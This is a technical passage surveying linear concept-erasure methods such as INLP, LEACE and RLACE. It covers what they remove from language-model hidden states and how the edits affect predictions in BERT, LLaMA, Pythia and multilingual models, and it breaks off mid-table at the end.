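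Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, an older set of word vectors. A linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the projected vectors still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find.

### Amnesic probing in BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT relies on grammatical labels. They removed part-of-speech information from BERT's last hidden state, which has 768 numbers, and passed the result to the layer that predicts words. They used a coarse set of 12 tags and a fine set of 45, and ran the test both with the target word visible in the input and with it masked.

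| Tags and input | Directions deleted | Accuracy before | After INLP | After random deletion | KL divergence, INLP / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, word visible | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 3.21 / 0.36 |
| Fine, word visible | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 7.63 / 4.61 |
| Coarse, word masked | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% | 3.36 / 0.45 |
| Fine, word masked | 675 | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 7.26 / 6.10 |

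The coarse tags give the clearer result. With the word visible, INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by fewer than 5. For the fine tags, INLP deleted most of the space, and random deletion alone lowered accuracy by 38 points.

The errors also suggest that BERT had lost grammatical information. With the word masked, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200.

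A feature can be easy to detect without mattering to the prediction. A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information only changed word prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%.

Elazar and colleagues also attached the correct tag to each edited state as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output layer. With coarse tags and the word visible, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the deletion. This suggests that INLP had left most other useful information in place. The result is weaker evidence that the missing tag caused the original drop, because the retrained layer may have learned to use the edited states in a new way. Adding the tag to unedited states also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the tag helps even when nothing has been deleted.

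*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) challenges a more basic assumption of INLP, that the classifier uses only features of the concept. The paper proves that a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible gap can also use features of the main task, even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. If a task feature separates the cases nearest the boundary, using it widens the gap. INLP then deletes a direction that mixes the two, which damages the task feature along with the concept. Accuracy on the task can therefore drop even if the model never used the concept, and enough rounds of INLP can destroy all the information in the hidden state.

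### Equal averages

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erase a label without training a classifier. They aim for linear guardedness, a term they adapted from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which means that no linear classifier can predict the label from the hidden states with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average hidden state.

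With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier can't beat a constant guess if all classes have the same average state. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average score. Because the classifier is linear, that average score is its score for the average state. This score is the same for every class, so always guessing it does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to reduce its loss.

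Equal averages also mean that no coordinate of the hidden state covaries with any label. The matrix Σ_hz holds these covariances, with one row per coordinate and one column per label. An edit that multiplies hidden states by P achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_hz = 0, so it has to delete the directions that the columns of Σ_hz span. With 18 tags there are at most 17 such directions, because the averages of 18 classes can differ in at most 17 independent ways. In BERT, Belrose and colleagues' method deleted 17 directions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

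The full formula for LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is

h′ = h − W⁺ P_z W (h − μ)

where μ is the average state. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P_z projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

An orthogonal projection sets the deleted coordinates to zero. LEACE replaces them with the best linear estimate from the remaining coordinates. The estimate can't reintroduce the label in linear form, because the remaining coordinates have no covariance with the label. LEACE moves the states the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that prevent linear prediction of the label. It is still a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is generally oblique, meaning that the subspace it projects onto is not perpendicular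 to the deleted directions.

Two orthogonal projection methods delete similar directions. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions by a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_hz. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) presented mean projection, which uses the differences between class averages. A single mean projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

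### The methods on four points

A small data set from Belrose and colleagues shows the difference. Let a and the label z each be +1 or −1, independently, and let the hidden state be (a, a + z).

| State | Label | After SAL | After LEACE | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
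| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. SAL sets that coordinate to zero, while LEACE sets it to a, its best estimate from the first coordinate. Both erase the label completely, but SAL moves the states by an average squared distance of 2 and LEACE by 1.

INLP starts with a classifier. The classifier with the widest gap between the classes uses the direction (−1, 1), because the second coordinate minus the first equals z. Deleting this direction leaves the class averages at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a new classifier can still label three of the four states correctly. To reach linear guardedness, INLP has to delete the other direction too, which moves every state to (0, 0). This also destroys a, which had nothing to do with the label, whereas LEACE deleted only one direction and kept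 a intact.

### BERT again, with fewer deletions

In 2025 Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with all three methods. Their results show that INLP can be as misleading for part of speech as it is for grammatical dependencies. The table gives results with the word visible, where the unedited accuracy is 94.1%.

| Method | Coarse tags: accuracy after erasure / random deletion | KL, erasure | Fine tags: accuracy after erasure / random deletion | KL, erasure |
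|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 73.0% / 90.2% | 1.99 | 14.6% / 4.9% | 6.08 |
| Mean projection | 86.9% / 94.1% | 0.49 | 65.4% / 93.9% | 1.63 |
| LEACE | 90.2% / 94.0% | 0.19 | 71.0% / 94.0% | 1.06 |

The original INLP result for fine tags did not replicate. INLP had to delete 765 directions this time instead of 585, and deleting 765 random directions did even more damage. Mean projection and LEACE deleted one direction per tag, 12 or 45 in all, and deleting that many random directions did almost no damage. With these two methods, erasing the fine tags clearly does more harm than random deletion.

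After each of the three methods, a linear probe's accuracy was close to the 13% achieved by always guessing the most common fine tag (11% after INLP, 17% after mean projection and 16% after LEACE). The methods therefore removed nearly the same linearly readable information, but INLP lowered word-prediction accuracy by 80 points and LEACE by only 23, so most of INLP's drop can't come from losing the tag.

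The number of deleted directions can overstate how much was removed. For fine-grained tags with the word masked, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 900 deletions in a 768-dimensional space, but the rank of the hidden states, which is their number of independent directions, fell by only 440.

The layer where part of speech seems to matter most also depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues edited one BERT layer at a time, LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6.

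### Erasing the tag at every layer

Erasing a label from one layer doesn't keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and deleted coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt much of the label, either from nonlinear traces or from the states of neighbouring words.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, edited its states, ran the next layer on the edited states, and repeated this through the last layer. Fitting all layers on the unedited model could leave part of the label in place, because each edit changes the states that later layers produce.

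LEACE can make states longer, as when it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) in the example. In some models, the states grew so much that the outputs became invalid. Blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, just enough to stop the total variance from rising, fixed this. Any such blend still erases the label.

The experiments covered three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to test them. A software tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels.

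| Model | Untouched | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
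| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

These figures are in bits per UTF-8 byte, which is the base-2 log loss averaged over the bytes of the text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. The original caption gives this unit but also calls the figures perplexity, which can't be below 1. If tokens averaged four bytes, the LLaMA 7B figures would correspond to a perplexity per token of about 7 with no erasure, 120 after LEACE and 8,000 after SAL.

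The last column shows the score of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone. Every model did worse than this baseline after SAL, as did three of the four Pythia models after LEACE.

### Use of the concept or collateral damage

Belrose and colleagues take the gap between LEACE and random erasure as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also note that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate that reliance. SAL and LEACE use the same rule to choose which directions to delete and give the same guarantee, but SAL raised the loss by 0.6 to 1.5 bits per byte more than LEACE did because the two methods replace the deleted coordinates differently.

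Some of the increase in loss under LEACE is probably collateral damage too. LEACE minimises how far the states move, which is a poor guide to the damage done to predictions. The frequency baseline, which ignores context entirely, provides more direct evidence. A model that has lost information but uses the rest well should never do worse than this baseline. Under LEACE, Pythia 6.9B's loss rose by 2.93 bits per byte and ended 0.91 above it. Missing information can't account for that 0.91, so the later layers must have processed the edited states incorrectly.

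Random erasure is also a weak control. The tag set has fewer than 20 labels, so the control deletes fewer than 20 directions, out of thousands in the larger models. Those directions may carry much less of the hidden states' variance than the ones that separate nouns from determiners. A control that removes equal variance, like those Jiang and Xu used, would give a fairer comparison.

Deletion may also create states that no text could produce. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, studied how BERT matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. English has no sentence in which "boy" is neither singular nor plural, so a state with that label deleted has no natural counterpart. They compared INLP with AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the state towards the opposite label. On a scale from 0 to 1, AlterRep scored 1.00 for changing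 the targeted label as intended and INLP scored 0.33. The two methods had similar side effects on another label. The probes used for scoring were trained only on unedited states, so INLP's low score may partly reflect how unfamiliar its output was.

Even a perfectly clean edit would leave it unclear whether a model has a general category of determiner or stores only individual words. There are few determiners, so their average state must lie close to the states from which the model predicts "the" and "a". Removing the differences between class averages therefore removes much of what distinguishes those words, and might lower accuracy on determiners in much the same way even if the model had no general category. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments, mean projection and LEACE both cut accuracy on determiners by 68 points and left accuracy on verbs unchanged, which fits either explanation.

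### What stays readable after LEACE

Linear guardedness leaves nonlinear information in place. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a test on text embeddings from the DIAL data set, in which LEACE deleted one of 300 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting a binary attribute fell only from 88.0% to 84.5%, where chance is 50%.

The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole, not the groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this leak is sometimes unavoidable. If a binary attribute is associated with a binary task label, no edit can guard the attribute both overall and within each task class while keeping a linear signal for the task.

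Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, and 20% of patients without one do. Suppose also that a linear score averages 1 point higher for a collapsed lung than for a healthy one. Everything else being equal, patients with tubes would then average 0.6 points more than those without. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so the edit has to lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.6 relative to patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that shift to guess who has a tube. The argument applies to any vectors with correlated labels, including the hidden states of language models, but the experiments used only image models.

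The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). TC-LEACE is a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall.

| Image embeddings | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Chest tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | Chest tube within a diagnosis, linear or nonlinear |
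|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.624 | 0.767 |

A linear probe for the tube that ignored the diagnosis scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so the usual check would not have detected the leak. Part of the linear leak in the table comes from applying the edit to new images. When the edit was fitted to the same images that the attacker saw, a linear classifier scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The leak that the proof predicts is therefore real but small here, and more of the remaining information is nonlinear.

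The loss of utility is larger. LEACE lowered the linear classifier's performance on collapsed lungs by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042 with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. Most of LEACE's loss therefore came from breaking the overall link between tubes and collapsed lungs, which anyone who knows the diagnosis could exploit anyway. A nonlinear classifier lost only 0.021 under LEACE, so the edit mostly hid the diagnosis from linear classifiers without destroying it. In a second experiment, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, TC-LEACE preserved more utility mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, and its advantage across all pairs did not pass the planned significance test.

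## Parity, brackets and correct answers: how many directions carry a feature

In BERT, INLP deleted 360 directions without fully hiding part of speech from a linear classifier, while LEACE fully hid it by deleting only 17. This difference makes it unclear what a count of deleted directions measures. Jiang counted deleted directions on tasks where a program can compute the right answer at every token. In the parity task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it reports how deeply the brackets are nested, from 0 to 10. In a third task, it tracks the order of three objects as the input shuffles them.

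### What deleting one direction can't show

Researchers often delete the single direction that a probe uses and take the change in the model's accuracy as a sign of whether the model needed the feature. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, the feature survived such a deletion. It also survived in 58 of 60 experimental runs, where a probe retrained after one deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

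On brackets, one deletion reduced a model's accuracy by close to a third. On parity and shuffling, the main text reports a loss of at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for a transformer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The feature was still readable after deletion, so the size of the loss doesn't show whether the model needs it.

A small loss in accuracy after deleting a direction can be misleading. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a pretrained model, on parity. Deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting about 255 directions removed 89% of its accuracy above chance. The first loss was small partly because of how the direction was found. Jiang rescales every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, and converting the result back to the original units gives large weights to coordinates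 that hardly vary. In this model, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it barely changed the hidden states.

### Deleting until the probe fails

Jiang therefore runs INLP until a retrained probe falls to chance or a budget of directions runs out. The budget is 100 directions when d = 128 and 256 when d = 768. Jiang then deletes the whole subspace inside the running model and compares the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. The measure is

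relative drop = (clean accuracy − edited accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

Chance is 50% for parity, so a fall from 100% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.8.

The table gives averages over four training runs for some of the small models, which have four layers and d = 128. The LSTM is an older design that reads its input one token at a time.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | Retrained probe (chance) | Relative drop | Drop, random directions |
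|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.5) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.5) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Shuffling, transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 100 | 0.446 (0.091) | 0.699 | 0.307 |

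The result is clearest in Mamba-2, where parity became almost unreadable and the model lost nearly all its accuracy above chance, while random deletion did no damage. Jiang concludes that models depend on these readable representations, even where deleting a single direction had suggested they don't.

The LSTM failed almost completely although a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so the drop does not show that the information was removed. A likely reason for the mismatch is that all the parity deletions in the table were made at the last layer. The model's task is to output parity, so the output layer that follows is in effect a frozen probe trained on unedited states, and it can fail while the information remains. The drop does show that the output layer uses the deleted directions. It would be more informative if parity were an intermediate step in a longer computation.

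The random control is also a weak test on parity. If an output layer decides between odd and even by the sign of a score w·h, deleting k of d random directions multiplies that score by 1 − k/d on average. With 100 of 128 directions deleted, the score shrinks to about 22% of its original value but usually keeps its sign. A choice among eleven depths depends on the relative sizes of many scores and is easier to change, which may be why random deletion did much more damage on brackets.

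In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, 23 deletions brought the probe down to 0.514, but the model lost no accuracy. Parity presumably survived in a nonlinear form that the model could use but a linear probe could not detect.

For brackets, Jiang prefers to compare the models after 32 deletions, when deleting random directions does little damage. The relative drop is 0.83 for the transformer and 0.56 for Mamba, against less than 0.04 for random directions. But probes could still read the depth well above chance after 100 deletions, so 32 deletions didn't erase it. By Jiang's argument, the comparison shows that the models rely on those 32 directions, but not whether they need the depth information.

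### The test in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M

Jiang repeated the procedure on two pretrained models with d = 768, after replacing their input and output layers and fine-tuning them on each task.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | Probe before → after | Relative drop | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.981 → 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.980 → 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
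| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.985 → 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.987 → 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the budget. The averages and standard deviations imply that three of these were Pythia runs on parity, which stopped after about 100 directions each, and that the remaining Pythia parity run used all 256, so the average of 140 doesn't describe a typical run. The relative drop also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The Pythia result on parity is good evidence that the deleted directions affect the output far more than random ones do, but poor evidence that parity occupies 140 dimensions.

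Parity remained partly readable in Mamba, so the drop of 0.89 can't show how the model performs without parity information. The bracket result for Pythia is even weaker evidence, because the 256 directions make up a third of the space, and deleting a random third causes a drop of 0.42. The extra drop of 0.50 from deleting the chosen directions is only a rough estimate of the damage specific to them, because the two kinds of damage may not be additive. The retrained probe also still scored 0.42, far above the chance level of 0.09.

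Jiang treats the drops from incomplete erasures as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. This is reasonable for total damage, but the drops aren't lower bounds on how much the model relies on the feature, because some of the damage may be collateral, and deleting more directions would add to that collateral damage. The random-subspace controls don't rule this out because they match the deleted subspaces in size but not in variance. Jiang matched variance only for single directions.

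The effect of deleting a direction also depends on the layer. On brackets, the probe on Pythia was most accurate at the last of the model's 12 layers, but deleting one direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it caused a drop of 30 percentage points. In Mamba, the corresponding peaks were also four layers apart. Jiang ran the full erasure only at the first layer where a probe came within half a point of its best accuracy, so the results don't show where in the network the model depends most on the feature.

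### Redundancy, or the wrong directions

Jiang attributes the large numbers to redundancy, since 768 coordinates can store more copies of a feature than 128 can. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues gave a similar reason for INLP's repeated rounds. But redundancy doesn't by itself make many deletions necessary. By the theorem in *LEACE*, an edit only has to make the class averages equal. Parity has two classes, so deleting the direction between their averages is enough, and eleven bracket depths need at most ten directions.

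Even in the two-coordinate example, h = (y, y), deleting one well-chosen direction removes both copies of y. If y is +1 or −1, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting the direction between them, (1, 1), turns every state into (0, 0).

INLP can miss this direction because a good predictor gives less weight to noisier coordinates. Suppose that h = (y + e₁, y + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise and e₂ has three times the variance of e₁. The best linear predictor of y weights the coordinates 3 to 1. Deleting (3, 1) leaves only the combination

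h₁ − 3h₂ = −2y + e₁ − 3e₂

from which a new probe can still read y if the noise is small. Deleting (1, 1) leaves h₁ − h₂ = e₁ − e₂, which doesn't contain y at all. As in the earlier four-point example, INLP needs a second deletion, which destroys the whole state.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP can delete more directions than necessary when the classifier is a linear regression. Their alternative, RLACE, sets up a game between a classifier and a projection:

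min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ loss(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ is a hidden state and yₙ its label. The classifier θ is trained to predict the label, while P removes k directions, chosen so that even the best available classifier does as badly as possible. The algorithm alternates between improving θ and improving P. Projections are hard to optimise over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The search therefore allows such averages as well, and in practice it ends close to a true projection.

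They tested both methods on BERT's hidden states for short biographies, after reducing the states to 300 dimensions. They aimed to hide each subject's gender while keeping their profession readable. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
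| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |

RLACE removed linear gender information with one well-chosen direction, while INLP used 100. Profession accuracy fell by 0.3 points with RLACE and 7.2 with INLP. Even when both methods removed 100 directions, RLACE reduced accuracy much less, so the number of directions alone doesn't determine the loss. Both methods leave some information that nonlinear classifiers can recover. In a similar test on word vectors, these classifiers still identified gender with over 90% accuracy after RLACE.

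In a forum comment, Ravfogel wrote that the work on RLACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, and that the attempt's failure was a surprise. INLP needs many directions even on the data used to fit it, so poor generalization to new data can't fully explain why it needs so many. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that some of INLP's side effects on word vectors didn't appear after a single mean projection, but did appear when random projections followed it. Many of INLP's later directions may therefore have little to do with the label.

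These results show that Jiang's counts measure how long INLP takes, and are a poor measure of how many directions carry parity or bracket depth. They also suggest a better experiment, which is to delete one direction for parity or ten for brackets. This could make the feature linearly unreadable while removing so little of the space that deleting the same number of random directions would do almost no damage.

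### Whether an answer is correct

INLP and RLACE differ in a similar way on a less artificial feature, whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then tested whether a classifier could tell the two apart from the hidden state at the last token. Scores are AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

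| Model | Before | RLACE, 1 direction | INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

The comparison is fair only if the same kind of probe produced both sets of scores. The INLP scores almost certainly came from a retrained probe. A frozen linear probe that loses its only direction gives every state the same output, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, but the AUROC on GPT-2's training data was still 0.94 after the first INLP deletion. Cho and colleagues don't state which probe they used for RLACE. If it was frozen, the RLACE scores don't show that the signal was gone, and the choice of probe could account for the whole gap.

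The two methods may also have started from different versions of the hidden states. The scores before RLACE are close to those Cho and colleagues got after compressing the states to between five and eight dimensions. INLP can't have run in a space that small, because its 32 rounds would have deleted every dimension. Its classifier also started with a perfect score on the GPT-2 training data, which suggests it had many more dimensions available and was partly fitting noise.

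RLACE most likely found a better direction, which would explain the gap without a different probe. Correctness is a two-way label, so one direction should be enough, and the BERT experiment found the same contrast under matched conditions. There, the 99.0% gender accuracy after one INLP deletion shows that the classifiers were retrained, and RLACE still reached chance. However, the published details don't rule out other explanations for the gap.

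Cho and colleagues do not infer from RLACE that correctness is one-dimensional, because deleting one direction can hide any two-way label from linear classifiers, however many dimensions the model uses for it. To estimate how many it uses, they swapped k coordinates between the states for correct and incorrect answers, using training to find the coordinates that would flip a classifier's prediction. The best scores came with one to five dimensions, but a single dimension scored within about 0.01 of the best in all five models. They made the swaps in stored states, so the results are evidence only about the dimensions the classifier uses, not those the model uses.

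In another experiment, Cho and colleagues added the correctness direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it generated answers, which lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised the rate to 61%, while random directions changed it by less than a percentage point over the same range. This is evidence that the correctness direction influences answers, but how much erasing it reduces utility is still unknown, because they measured only detection scores after erasure.

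## Language identity: what remains after projection and what happens to the answers

A multilingual model has to represent both what a text means and which language it is in. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two in multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They ran 20 rounds of INLP on words from 15 languages. The directions the classifiers used formed a language subspace, and the remaining directions formed its complement.

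They then grouped the vectors by similarity, without using language labels, and calculated the V-measure, which is 100% when the groups match the languages exactly.

| Vectors | Unedited | Language subspace kept | Complement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 35.5% | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Last layer | 80.5% | 90.35% | 11.4% |

When Gonen and colleagues deleted the language subspace from both BERT's hidden states and its output embeddings, the share of English words among its ten most likely predictions for words in English sentences fell from 78% to 41%. The predictions stayed about as close in meaning to the original word (an average cosine of 0.44, down from 0.47), so many of the new ones were translations.

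In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) measured how projection affects perplexity in XLM-R, a similar model. They projected each language's states around that language's mean, keeping only the directions along which the states varied most. This left a median of 335 of the 768 directions but raised perplexity only slightly. Using another language's directions and mean raised it much more. When they used the other language's directions with the correct mean, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace. In those layers, languages therefore differ largely in where their states are centred.

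### Deleting language to improve reasoning

If languages differ mainly in their average representations, removing the differences between those averages should bring translations closer together. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on multilingual BERT in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* by measuring how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation. Removing the differences raised accuracy across 36 languages from 37.5% to 44.6%.

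Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, hoped that the same kind of deletion would also help models reason. They took the idea from brain studies in which the regions that process language stay largely inactive during reasoning. Their edit shrinks the language subspace by up to 40% in the middle layers, where they expected language to interfere with reasoning. It then amplifies the subspace by up to 40% in the upper layers so that the model still answers in the language of the question.

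They tested ten models on MGSM, a set of 250 primary-school maths problems in eleven languages. Average accuracy rose in every model, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 69.8% to 70.8%, and the share of responses in the question's language rose from 79.8% to 84.4%.

Zhao and colleagues chose the edit strengths by searching a grid for the best results, which may explain some of these gains. If the search used the test problems, the best setting would tend to beat the unedited model even if none of the edits had any effect, because the scores are noisy. Two evaluations of Qwen2.5-3B gave gains of 2.2 and 3.2 points, so a one-point difference may mean little.

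In QwQ-32B, stronger deletion raised accuracy on Thai problems by more than 10 points, but the share of answers in Thai fell from 90% to below 40%. Zhao and colleagues also found that deletion moved the hidden states of other languages towards those of English, and that models increasingly answered in English.

An experiment in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence about what remains after deletion. They split the states at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B into a language part and its complement, then traced each part's contribution to the output while holding the model's attention and feed-forward activations fixed. The prompts were questions in English, French or German about a Dutch mathematician's native language. The language part produced words such as "the", "né" and "nicht", depending on the language of the prompt. The complement's top word was the English "Dutch"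 for all three prompt languages.

The upper layers seem to matter most for the language of the output. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the subspace in those layers sharply reduced the share of answers in the right language. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that deleting two directions specific to a language raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss on text in that language, with little effect on other languages. The increase was generally larger in later layers. For English, however, the deletion hardly changed the loss at most layers.

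Even one direction can control the output language. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took a direction that separates English from Chinese and added it to the hidden states at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, a 24-layer model. With English prompts, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after adding a random direction of the same length.

### Averages and translations

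Punglia and colleagues examined the reasoning claim with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 7,500 competition problems from the MATH data set, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages, and found language directions from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They compared two methods.

MEAN-SVD, which Zhao and colleagues also used, averages the hidden states in each language. It splits the eleven averages into a shared vector and the directions in which they differ, which are perpendicular to the shared vector. It then takes the k directions that account for most of the difference, where k can be at most ten because there are eleven averages.

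DIFFPCA compares translations of the same problem. For problem i in language l, it computes

rᵢₗ = hᵢₗ − (1/L) Σₘ hᵢₘ

which is the difference between that version's hidden state and the average over all L versions of the problem. It scales each difference to length one, so that a few very long vectors can't dominate, and uses PCA to find the k directions along which the differences vary most. With this method, k can exceed ten.

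To measure how well a subspace follows translation, Punglia and colleagues take the vector v between two translations of a problem and compute the fraction of its squared length that lies in the subspace:

capture = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

A subspace can capture most of this variation and still be the wrong one to delete. Suppose two problems have the following hidden states after subtracting their overall average.

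| Problem and language | Hidden state | After deleting (1, 0) | After deleting (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, English | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Problem 1, Chinese | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Problem 2, English | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Problem 2, Chinese | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |

The average English state is (0, 1) and the average Chinese state is (0, −1), so MEAN-SVD picks the direction (0, 1). Translation changes the first coordinate more, although in opposite directions for the two problems, so DIFFPCA picks (1, 0). For problem 1, the vector between the translations is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. DIFFPCA's direction captures 16/20, or 80%, of that, and MEAN-SVD's captures the other 20%. But after DIFFPCA's direction is deleted, the second coordinate still identifies the language perfectly. Deleting MEAN-SVD's direction makes the English and Chinese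 states indistinguishable as groups.

### How much ten directions capture

In all four models, capture fell through the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The table gives the results for k = 10 at the middle layer where MEAN-SVD captured least. For the MATH figures, Punglia and colleagues used half of the problems to find the directions and the other half to measure capture.

| Model | MATH, MEAN-SVD / DIFFPCA | MGSM, MEAN-SVD / DIFFPCA |
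|---|---|---|
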